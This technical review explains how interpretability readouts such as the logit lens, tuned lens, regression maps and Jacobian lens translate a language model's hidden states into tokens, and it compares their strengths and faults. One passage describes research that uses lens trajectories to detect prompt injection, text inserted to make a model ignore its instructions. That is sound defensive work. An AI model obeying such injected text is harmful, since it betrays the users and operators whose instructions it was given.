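# Translating hidden states between layers and between language models: linear maps, the Jacobian lens and direct unembedding

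## What is a hidden state, and how can the model's own unembedding read it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Along the way it computes a long series of vectors called hidden states. Each is a list of a few thousand unlabelled numbers, which some interpretability methods try to turn into a few readable words. The oldest of these methods takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and applies the operation that the model normally uses only on the last one. Newer methods first multiply the hidden state by a matrix meant to translate it into the coordinates of a later layer or a different model. Some researchers fit that matrix by regression or training. Others compute it from the model's derivatives, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.,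 2026) does with the Jacobian lens. Researchers disagree about whether translation reveals anything that methods requiring less computation miss, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing exactly what the oldest method does.

### From tokens to next-token scores

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector with $d$ entries for each token, called the embedding $h_0$. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, $d$ is 2,304.

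The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum at a given position is the residual stream. The hidden state $h_l$ is the value of that sum after layer $l$. If $F_l$ stands for everything that layer $l$ adds, then

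$$h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l(h_{l-1}).$$

(The notation hides one thing: through attention, $F_l$ also depends on the states at earlier positions.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, unrolls this recursion all the way back to the embedding. For reading a middle layer it is more useful to stop at $l$. With $L$ for the last layer,

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}).$$

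So the final hidden state is the middle one plus whatever the later layers add. What follows depends on the size and direction of that addition.

To get from $h_L$ to a prediction, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The result is one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

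$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)).$$

For normalisation, the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then rescales each entry by a learned constant. (Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean.) Doubling every entry of $h$ therefore doesn't change the prediction, which depends only on the direction of the hidden state, not on its length. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of tokens either, so they can be ranked by the inner product between $h$ and one fixed vector per token, which is that token's row of $W_U$ with the learned constants multiplied in. This vector is the token's lens vector, and every linear readout has its own set of lens vectors.

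### The logit lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried applying this last step to hidden states from the middle of GPT-2. The method became known as the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)).$$

Direct unembedding needs no training or data. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that, in GPT-2, the distributions it produced converged roughly monotonically on the model's final answer across the layers. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's output, so an implementation is easy to check. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why instructions to avoid a word backfire, ran that check on every prompt.

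At any earlier layer $l$, the formula differs from the true output because it leaves out the sum of the later $F_k$. If every later $F_k$ were zero, $h_L$ would equal $h_l$ and the logit lens would be exact. Using the logit lens therefore amounts to treating all the later layers as the identity function, as *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, puts it. In terms of translation matrices, the logit lens is the case where the matrix is the identity.

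A toy calculation in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) helps show how bad that approximation is. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length one, the expected squared length of the sum after $l$ layers is $l$, so each new layer is a smaller part of the total. The same assumption implies that the cosine of the angle between $h_l$ and $h_L$ is roughly $\sqrt{l/L}$. This is 0.32 one tenth of the way through the network, 0.71 halfway and 0.95 nine tenths of the way. Because the normalisation discards length, only the angle matters, and it is small late in the network.

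Unlike the toy model's layers, real layers do not add independent unit vectors. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a layer can in principle enlarge its output to keep pace with the growing residual stream. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states often change sharply at the last layer, where the toy model predicts the least change. The logit lens therefore tends to work at late layers of residual networks, but there are exceptions.

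There is some direct evidence that individual layers change little. Belrose and colleagues replaced each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B with the identity, one at a time, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Only removing the first layer made much difference; removing any other layer made predictions almost imperceptibly worse. This doesn't justify using the logit lens in the middle of the network, because the other 31 layers were still running and could make up for the missing one, whereas the logit lens at layer 16 removes the whole second half at once.

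Besides missing many terms, an early hidden state $h_l$ can hold information in directions that $W_U$ cannot read, because training applies $W_U$ only to the final hidden state. Later layers can still use this information and move it into directions that $W_U$ can read before the end. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the logit lens as reading all layers as if they shared one coordinate system, which often fails before representations have rotated into the output's coordinates. Practitioners therefore use the lens only where its output is legible. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how models choose between writing systems, for example, limits its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers.

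Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured this pattern in Gemma-2-2B by counting how often the logit lens ranked the correct next token first. Each prompt had a single correct next token and belonged to one of five families: arithmetic, capitals, sequences such as the days of the week, word transformations and analogies. Accuracy was zero for all five families in layers 0 to 15 of 26 and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. The best layer reached 71% for sequences but only 28% for capitals, where the model itself answered 60% of the prompts correctly.

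A score of zero does not show that the information is absent. Billa also trained a small MLP to correct the hidden state before the unembedding, and for sequences this scored 91% at layer 5, where the logit lens still scored zero. Because the MLP is nonlinear and was trained on the right answers, it may have learned to work out that Thursday follows Wednesday, rather than reading an answer the model had already computed. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of inferring from a low logit-lens score that information is missing, as is often done. *Semantic Gravity Wells* found the probability of the target word near zero through layers 0 to 21 of a 28-layer model and concluded that the target was not yet active there. The measurement shows only that applying $W_U$ did not yet recover the target at those layers.

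### Faults known by 2023

In 2021, soon after direct unembedding appeared, nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo models. He tried a variant that applies the last layer before unembedding and skips only the layers between, so it reads $h_l + F_L(h_l)$ instead of $h_l$. This helped only partly. In Belrose and colleagues' example for GPT-Neo-2.7B, nothing interpretable emerges before layer 21.

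The 2023 paper that proposed the tuned lens, a replacement for the logit lens that trains one affine map per layer, is also the standard catalogue of the logit lens's faults. Those faults help the paper's case for a replacement, but they are real. The logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and on OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of the layers, its top token was often just the input token at that position. Someone who took the readout for the model's current guess would conclude that the model often expected the input token to repeat.

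The second fault is statistical bias. A readout is unbiased if, for every token in the vocabulary, the average probability it gives that token over a large body of text equals the average in the model's real output. Belrose and colleagues measured the disagreement between these averages as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses in bits how far one distribution lies from another. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 or 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. The bias undermines the popular description of these readouts as a belief that the model revises layer by layer. A rational forecaster's beliefs do not move in a predictable direction, but the logit lens's predictions on GPT-Neo do, because they keep giving the same tokens too little probability until the end of the network.

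Part of the explanation is that zero is an arbitrary stand-in for what the missing layers would add. If the later layers add, on average, a vector far from zero, then a state without that average is unlike the states the unembedding was trained on.

The rest has to do with how hidden states drift from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer of Pythia 12B, which records how much the states vary in each direction and which entries vary together, and compared the layers pairwise. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, the covariances became smoothly less alike as the distance between layers grew. This is what one would expect if the network gradually changes the coordinates in which it stores information, and it is the main reason for applying a translation matrix before $W_U$.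 The evidence is indirect, because covariances can also drift when later layers hold different information, which a change of coordinates would not repair.

### Three aims of a readout

Whether the logit lens is faulty depends on what it is for. The bias measurement compares the readout with the model's final output, which is the right standard if the readout is meant to predict the next token. Prediction is a sensible aim with a clear measure of success, but people use the same lists of tokens for two other purposes, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

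One of these is naming an intermediate concept, which the model has to work out on the way to an answer and which appears neither in the prompt nor as the next token. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, gives an example with the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens's top eight tokens include fillers such as "been" and "not" at the lower of the layers shown, "spider" and "legs" after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. A readout that matched the model's final distribution at every layer would be flawless by the standard of next-token prediction. But it would be useless to someone who wants to see the intermediate step, because it would have "eight" near the top throughout and might never show "spider".

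Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, a tool for visualising the flow of information in GPT models, kept the plain logit lens partly because they wanted to see the model's interim hypotheses rather than a closer match to its final output. It is hard to check whether the lens shows these hypotheses, because nobody has an independent record of which concepts a model used. The experimenter therefore supplies the expected word, and a list that contains "spider" looks convincing largely because the reader already knows the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, adds that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list.

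The remaining aim is to find a direction that changes behaviour. The researcher adds a steering vector $v$ to the hidden state, $h_l + \alpha v$, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output changes as intended. Billa's results suggest that steering is partly related to reading. Across 24 two-answer concept families, the peak accuracy of the logit lens predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. But he measured steering by the change in the probability of a single next token, and the logit lens also reads next-token scores, so the correlation is partly due to how he measured steering. When he compared the five more varied families, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was not statistically significant. Successful steering also doesn't establish what a direction represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a direction that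 makes a model refuse more or less often may be only one of the ways the model represents refusing, or only part of that representation.

A translation map can be compared with three baselines, whatever its aim. Direct unembedding needs no training, so a map has to produce something that $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)$ does not. A probe, which is a classifier trained with labels on the raw hidden state, shows how much information about the labels $h_l$ already contains, since no linear map can add any. A classifier given only the words of the prompt shows how much an observer could guess without looking inside the model.

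## What do maps fitted by regression or training recover?

In March 2023, two groups separately tried to improve on direct unembedding (the logit lens) by fitting a translation matrix to data. One group used ordinary linear regression, while Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens. Both methods predict a model's final output from its middle layers much better than the logit lens does, and later work has mostly confirmed this. Researchers have since disputed whether a readout that predicts the output well also shows what a hidden state contains.

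### A least-squares jump between layers

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, began by running sentences through a model. In each sentence they picked one token position at random and saved the hidden state there after every layer. For any layer $l$ and any later layer $l'$, this gave them one pair of states per sentence. They then solved for the matrix that carries the first state of each pair as close as possible to the second:

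$$A_{l',l} = \arg\min_A \sum_s \lVert A\,h_l^{(s)} - h_{l'}^{(s)} \rVert^2,$$

where $s$ runs over the sentences. To read layer $l$, they set $l'$ to the final layer $L$, multiplied the hidden state by $A_{L,l}$ and unembedded the result as usual. A single matrix multiplication thus replaces all the layers in between. It works on one position at a time, so it can't fetch information from other tokens as attention does. Anything it gets right must be predictable from that one hidden state.

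They tested the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and $d = 1600$, and a 24-layer BERT, an older kind of model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. They fitted the matrices on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on another 3,000. The baseline was the identity matrix, which is the logit lens when the target is the final layer.

The regression approximated later states better than the identity did throughout both networks. In BERT, the identity failed completely between most pairs of layers. To test whether the better approximation also improved predictions, Yom Din and colleagues measured how often the readout's top token matched the top token of the model's real output. In GPT-2, the regression beat the identity by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to 44. In the early layers, the regression's top token matched the model's 28% to 45% of the time and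 was among the model's top ten 62% to 82% of the time. In BERT, the identity scored close to zero for the first ten layers, while the regression matched the model's top token more than a quarter of the time from layer 3 on.

One of their BERT examples gives a better idea of what these scores mean. The sentence is "Aldridge had shoulder surgery in ___", and these are the top three tokens for the blank:

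| Readout | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 (real output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | fellowship, employment, agreement | cyclist, emergencies, seniors | september, november, december |
| Regression | time, it, her | 2009, 2008, 2010 | september, november, december |

At layer 12 the regression gives "years", which is the same kind of word as the full model's final prediction, "months". At layer 4 it gives common words that would fit many sentences. The group's manual check counted a token as plausible if it was grammatical in context. By that standard, 85.4% of the regression's top-five tokens were plausible, against 52.8% for the identity. The check shows that the regression's output is more sensible, but "years" and the generic words from layer 4 would pass it easily.

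The matrices also worked on kinds of text they weren't fitted on. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted them on news sentences and tested them on Wikipedia, or the reverse, agreement in a 24-layer GPT-2 was 5.5% to 8% lower than with matrices fitted on the same kind of text as the test, and agreement in BERT barely changed.

Another experiment by Yom Din and colleagues suggests why a matrix that uses only one position works this well. They kept the later layers running but replaced one type of component in them with a linear fit. Replacing attention did less harm than replacing the MLPs or the normalisation. They speculate that the model has often gathered most of the context it needs by the later layers, and that late attention matters only in more delicate cases.

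They proposed the method partly to save computation. An early-exit system stops running layers for a token once the prediction looks settled. Their system unembedded the translated state at each layer and stopped when the gap between the two highest probabilities exceeded $0.9\lambda + 0.1e^{-4i/N}$, where $i$ is the token's position, $N$ is the average length of the input, and a higher $\lambda$ requires a larger gap. At 95% agreement with the full 24-layer GPT-2, the regression saved about 3.3 layers per token, compared with 1.4 for the identity. For BERT, the figures were 4.8 and 3.5.

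These figures are counts of layers and don't include the computation for the exit test. In this GPT-2 model, the unembedding has about four times as many weights as one layer. Running the test after every layer would take more computation than it saved, so the regression could make the model faster only if the test took less computation or ran less often.

### The tuned lens

Least squares treats an error in the final hidden state the same way whether or not it affects the prediction. Belrose and colleagues avoided this by fitting the output distribution directly. Their readout is

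$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l),$$

with one matrix $A_l$ and one constant vector $b_l$ per layer. The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average contribution of the later layers, and $A_l$ corrects for the drift in coordinates. Training adjusts both to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l)\big)\right],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $p$ is the model's own final next-token distribution for the same position.

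Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's output rather than the true next word, so that training would not reward the lens for computing answers that the model never produces.

Training starts with $A_l$ at the identity and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, roughly 66 million tokens in total. A full set of lenses took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics cards. The lens reuses the model's own $W_U$, so it learns only a $d \times d$ matrix per layer. Training a new unembedding for each layer would require learning a row for each of the 50,000 to 250,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues found that this took longer and often gave worse results.

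They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower the more probability a readout gives to the word that actually comes next. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across all the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. On BLOOM 560M, where the logit lens fails, they compared the two with and without nostalgebraist's trick of keeping the model's last layer. The tuned lens was substantially better both ways, so the trick and the training fix different things. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens also greatly reduced the logit lens's bias. (For the GPT-Neo models, both readouts kept the last layer.)

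Low bias alone is weak evidence, because a readout that ignored the hidden state and always gave the model's average output would have zero bias. The perplexity results are more informative, because such a readout would have poor perplexity.

A lens trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a small loss. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. The extra divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text, and there was no significant loss on conversations. Someone studying a fine-tuned model can therefore often reuse the base model's lens.

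Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same parts of the hidden state as the model. They found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens's output and the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the lens isn't predicting the output from features the model never uses. Later criticism starts from the fact that the test doesn't show which word to attach to a direction.

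Neither 2023 paper compared the tuned lens with the regression map. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested the tuned lens on Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent networks that don't use attention. The tuned lens again had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer. This test shares an author and most of its code with the original work but covers quite different models.

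### Predicting the answer early

The most direct criticism comes from the developers of a competing method, the Jacobian lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared the top tokens from the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens at each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six prompts. On one prompt, the model has to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth.

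On the other prompts, the tuned lens also gave the next token: whitespace for a line of poetry and a face drawn in text characters, and the next letter for the sequence of a fluorescent protein. Intermediate concepts such as "Mars", and "nine" in a sum, appeared in some layers but ranked below output predictions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens picks up early signs of what kind of token is coming and gives the most likely token of that kind from then on. BERT's years and months fit this description well.

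This comparison uses only six prompts, which Gurnee and colleagues picked to illustrate the faults of the two older lenses. Their larger comparison, on prompts with known intermediate concepts, supports the same conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* draws the same distinction between what a model will predict and what it is computing, but it relies on their paper and so adds no independent evidence.

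There is also a good reason to expect the result regardless of which prompts are chosen. Suppose a middle-layer state contains a direction for Mars and another for a question about colour, and no layer has yet combined them. Training can fit the matrix so that the Mars direction adds 2 to the scores of "red", "planet" and "rover", which tend to follow states containing it, and the colour direction adds 2 to the scores of "red", "blue" and "green" for the same reason. "Red" then scores 4, and the other four words score 2 each. The lens has therefore done the last step of the reasoning, by addition, before the model has.

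The readout "red" would correctly predict the output but misdescribe what the state contains. Training would still reward it, because the loss depends only on how close the readout is to the final distribution.

Belrose and colleagues' safeguard, which is to train the lens to match the model's output, does not prevent this. It keeps the lens from learning answers that the model never reaches, but the output depends on all the layers, including those after $l$. The lens can therefore give an answer at layer $l$ that the model computes only in later layers.

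*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, gives a similar explanation. If a hidden state represents basketball, a regression predicts what the final layer will represent, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The reviewer describes the tuned lens as a regression between hidden states, which is actually the method of Yom Din and colleagues. The objection applies to both methods, because both fit a map to the results of later computation.

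Claude may still have worked out "red" by layer 38, in a form that the other two lenses missed. We would see a correct prediction whether or not it had, so we can't tell from agreement with the output.

### The constant term in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues also examined how the tuned lens gets its advantage in layers 0 to 33, roughly the first third of the network. They compared its lens vectors with those of the logit lens, token by token, and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. Lens vectors depend on $A_l$ but not on $b_l$, so this similarity shows that the matrix changed them very little. When they removed $b_l$, the divergence between the two readouts fell to nearly zero.

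In these layers, then, the tuned lens is approximately $\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l)$. It improves on the logit lens by adding the same vector, $b_l$, at every position of every text. This vector does not depend on the input, but $h_l$ does, so Gurnee and colleagues' conclusion that the tuned lens is ignoring the input is strictly true only of the improvement. How much $h_l$ matters depends on its length compared with that of $b_l$, and early hidden states are often short.

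A constant can improve a prediction score because some tokens are much more common than others. If a lens had to give the same distribution everywhere, it would get the lowest average divergence by giving the model's average output, in which commas and common words rank high. Moving a prediction part of the way towards that average helps whenever the hidden state alone gives a poor prediction.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a 2026 blog post by a self-described beginner, shows the size of this effect. The post is weak evidence about the Jacobian lens, but its checks on the scoring are useful. GPT-2's final step adds a fixed score to each token, and these scores correlate with the logarithm of token frequency at 0.66. At layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the logit lens gave the model's eventual top token a median rank of 43 in a vocabulary of 50,000. When the blogger subtracted the fixed scores,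 the median rank worsened from 43 to 910.

In another run, the blogger kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian lens's matrix. This sparse lens agreed with the model's output more than the logit lens did at 7 of 11 layers. But over 60 prompts, its top token was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. A lens can evidently score higher on agreement with the output while revealing almost nothing about the text being processed.

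It is less clear how far the finding about $b_l$ generalises. The original recipe starts $A_l$ at the identity and trains it for only 250 steps. If Gurnee and colleagues trained their lens similarly, a matrix close to the identity could mean either that no better linear map exists in those layers or that training stopped before reaching one.

The least-squares maps do not have this problem, because regression has no starting point, and they did much better than the identity in the early layers of GPT-2 and BERT. Some of that gain could still come from a constant shift, even though the maps have no $b_l$. As Belrose and colleagues point out, if every hidden state has a large component along some direction, a readout can use that component as a bias term. Subtracting each layer's average state before fitting the maps would show how much of the gain remains without a constant shift.

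In at least one published example, the tuned lens's readout at early layers depends on the input. Paulo and colleagues show a small Mamba model in which the readouts of the first layers are the input tokens. Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a hidden state that has hardly changed since the embedding scores highest for its own token. A lens matrix close to the identity preserves this match, and the lens's constant was evidently too small to hide it. The readout describes the state accurately here, but it only repeats the prompt.

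### Uses for which the output is the right target

These criticisms matter for finding intermediate concepts, but much less for predicting the output, which is mostly what the 2023 papers claimed to do. An early-exit system needs to predict the full model's output, so it helps if a matrix can get from Mars to "red" without running the remaining layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens was the best predictor of the model's output at every depth, and that their own lens was worse at this than the logit lens for most of the network. They regard that as a strength, since they did not design their lens to predict the output.

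The choice of lens also matters for studying how a prediction develops. Belrose and colleagues defined the prediction depth of a prompt as the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. They compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer to the same prompt. With the tuned lens, the two were positively correlated on all eleven tasks, and more strongly than with the logit lens on eight of them. On a task about duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so a bad readout can reverse the conclusion.

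A lens trained to match a model's output can still give a different answer. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing examples with wrong answers. The tuned lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final one. The lens had been trained on each model's typical behaviour, and on these unusual prompts its early-layer answers were more accurate than the model's final ones.

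They also used these trajectories to detect prompt injection, in which text inserted into a prompt tells the model to ignore its instructions. They recorded the probability of each possible answer at every layer of Pythia 12B and trained standard outlier detectors on normal prompts only. On five of nine tasks, the detectors separated normal from injected prompts almost perfectly. A simple distance measure on the raw hidden states of the middle layer also scored perfectly on those five. The tuned lens clearly beat this measure on only one of the nine tasks, so translating the states into token probabilities added little to detection.

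*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) offers a more recent defence. It uses sequences generated by a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step, so the true next-symbol probabilities are known. The researchers trained tuned lenses in the standard way, on the language model's output alone. Even so, the readouts from the middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output. The researchers infer that a nearly optimal prediction is available in the early to middle layers, and that later layers make it slightly worse, perhaps by bringing in expectations from ordinary text.

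That explanation is reasonable, but there is a more mundane one. An affine map is too simple to reproduce every detail of the output it was trained on. If some of the model's errors are irregular, a lens that averages over them will be more accurate than the model, even if no layer ever held the better prediction.

For some purposes, the choice of lens may not matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can be used to explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses to check its layer-by-layer results. The change appeared to make no significant difference on 100 held-out prompts built around yes-or-no questions. The paper calls this check exploratory because it trained each lens only once and sampled few layers.

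## How does an averaged Jacobian turn a middle-layer state into words?

The Jacobian lens takes its map from the model's derivatives, whereas regression and the tuned lens fit theirs to the results of later computation. If you change one entry of a middle-layer hidden state slightly and run the remaining layers, every entry of the final hidden state changes slightly too. The Jacobian is the $d \times d$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the final state changes with entry $j$ of the middle one. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, computes this matrix exactly.

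A network is nonlinear, so its Jacobian varies across texts and positions. To get one matrix that works as a lens, researchers have to average the Jacobian over a set of texts, and the meaning of the readout depends heavily on which set they choose.

### One map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, averaged over texts that express a single relation, such as which instrument a person plays. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the open model GPT-J predicts "trumpet". Let $s$ be a middle-layer hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis", and let $F(s)$ be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. Close to some reference subject $s_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

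$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0), \qquad W = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s_0}.$$

If $F$ is nearly linear across the whole relation, the same $W$ should also map Carol Jantsch to "tuba". Hernandez and colleagues computed $W$ and the constant $b = F(s_0) - Ws_0$ for eight subjects, then averaged each over the eight. They began every prompt with the other seven facts to show which relation they meant. The final map is $\beta W s + b$. It includes the factor $\beta$, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, because $W$ alone underestimated how much the output changes.

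Hernandez and colleagues tested the method on 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J already got right, and counted how often the map's top token matched the model's. In 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. It did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but neither this map nor any of the alternatives they tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

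A linear regression fitted to the same eight examples did worse than the Jacobian. This isn't surprising, because each example gives the regression only one input state and its output, while the Jacobian at that example also describes how the output responds to a small change in any direction. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so eight pairs of states leave most of the regression matrix undetermined.

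Hernandez and colleagues also used the inverse of the map to compute a change to Miles Davis's hidden state that should make the model answer "guitar". Such edits tended to succeed more often for relations with more accurate maps, with a correlation of 0.84 when the settings were chosen to make the edits work best. The correlation was weaker when they chose the settings for accuracy instead.

The map can also recover a fact that the model is not about to state. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then ask for the fact again. GPT-J ranked the true answer first on 2% of them. The relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first on 54% and in the top three on 71%. But the user has to choose the relation in advance, so the map doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know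 which relation the state involves.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on OLMo-3-7B and found the same spread, with 87.5% agreement for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They then built a Jacobian readout without using the relation, from the neutral prompt "{} is known for" with the subject in place of the brackets, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each relation's question. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how well the relation's own map worked. They conclude that a map works mainly when the subject's hidden state already carries the answer prominently.

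Some maps succeed because both studies score only the first token of an answer. In the university relation, the model's first token is "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a map can do well there without containing much information about anyone's education. Rohweder and colleagues also point out that they chose each map's layer and $\beta$ on the same subjects they scored it on, which makes the percentages somewhat too high.

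### A matrix that is exact for one text

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) avoids averaging by computing a set of matrices that reproduces a model's output exactly, but for one text only. The method works because each operation in many current models has the form $A(x)\,x$, where $A(x)$ is a matrix that depends on the input. RMSNorm, for example, multiplies $x$ by a number computed from $x$, and attention mixes vectors using weights computed from the text. Golden runs the model, freezes all these numbers at the values they took, and differentiates the resulting function, which gives one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the results reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. The ordinary Jacobian of the same text gives a much larger error.

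The function $f(x) = x \cdot x$ illustrates this kind of exactness. At $x = 3$, freezing the first factor leaves multiplication by 3, which gives the correct value, $3 \times 3 = 9$. Multiplying by the ordinary derivative, 6, gives 18 instead. But if $x$ rises to 3.01, $f$ rises by about 0.06, which matches the derivative ($6 \times 0.01$) and not the frozen factor ($3 \times 0.01$). The frozen matrices reproduce the model's output for the original input, while the Jacobian describes how the output would change if the state were slightly different. Golden states that the reconstruction fails even for inputs close to the original, so the matrices have to be recomputed for every text, which takes about ten seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B.

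Exactness also does little to help find intermediate concepts, because if the matrices reproduce the model's final vector, unembedding the result just gives the model's own prediction. Golden therefore decodes the main directions of the matrices separately. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the decoded words include "most" and "first" on the output side, both plausible next words, and "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side.

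### Averaging over ordinary text

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues average the ordinary Jacobian over about as broad a set of texts as possible, a sample resembling the model's training data. For each layer $l$ they define

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right],$$

where $t$ is the position of the hidden state they nudge and $t'$ is a position, either the same or later, where they measure the effect on the final hidden state. The readout is then

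$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big).$$

When $J_l$ is the identity, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* used this to check a new implementation, which matched the logit lens exactly.

Adding a tiny multiple $\varepsilon h$ of a hidden state $h$ to the layer-$l$ state at a random position in a random text shifts the final states from that position onwards by $\varepsilon J_l h$ on average, to first order. The lens ranks tokens by how much this shift favours them. It therefore interprets a hidden state from one text by the average effect that adding a small amount of the same vector would have in other texts.

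The lens is therefore not an approximation of the model's output. Rohweder and colleagues point out that it drops the constant term of the Taylor expansion, which the relation maps keep. In their version of a relation map, the prediction is

$$\operatorname{mean}_i F(s_i) + \beta\,\operatorname{mean}_i J_i(s - s_i),$$

where the $s_i$ are the reference subjects and $J_i$ is the Jacobian at each. The first term is the same for every subject, and unless $\beta$ is large enough, it dominates, so that the map gives much the same answer for everyone. Dropping it makes sense if the aim is to see what is particular to one hidden state. It also makes $\beta$ unnecessary, because the normalisation discards the length of $J_l h_l$ anyway.

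The derivative is only reliable for small changes, though, and $h_l$ is the entire hidden state. Multiplying $h_l$ by $J_l$ assumes that the effect stays proportional to the change even when the change is large, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over texts because a single text's Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with its particular use of that concept in that text. Suppose a hidden state contains a direction for Mars. Strengthening this direction might mainly favour "red" in a text about the planet's colour and "Phobos" in a text about its moons. If it also favours "Mars" a little in most texts, averaging will keep "Mars" and weaken the rest. How well this works depends on the texts, since "red" would also survive the averaging if mentions of Mars in ordinary writing led to it often enough.

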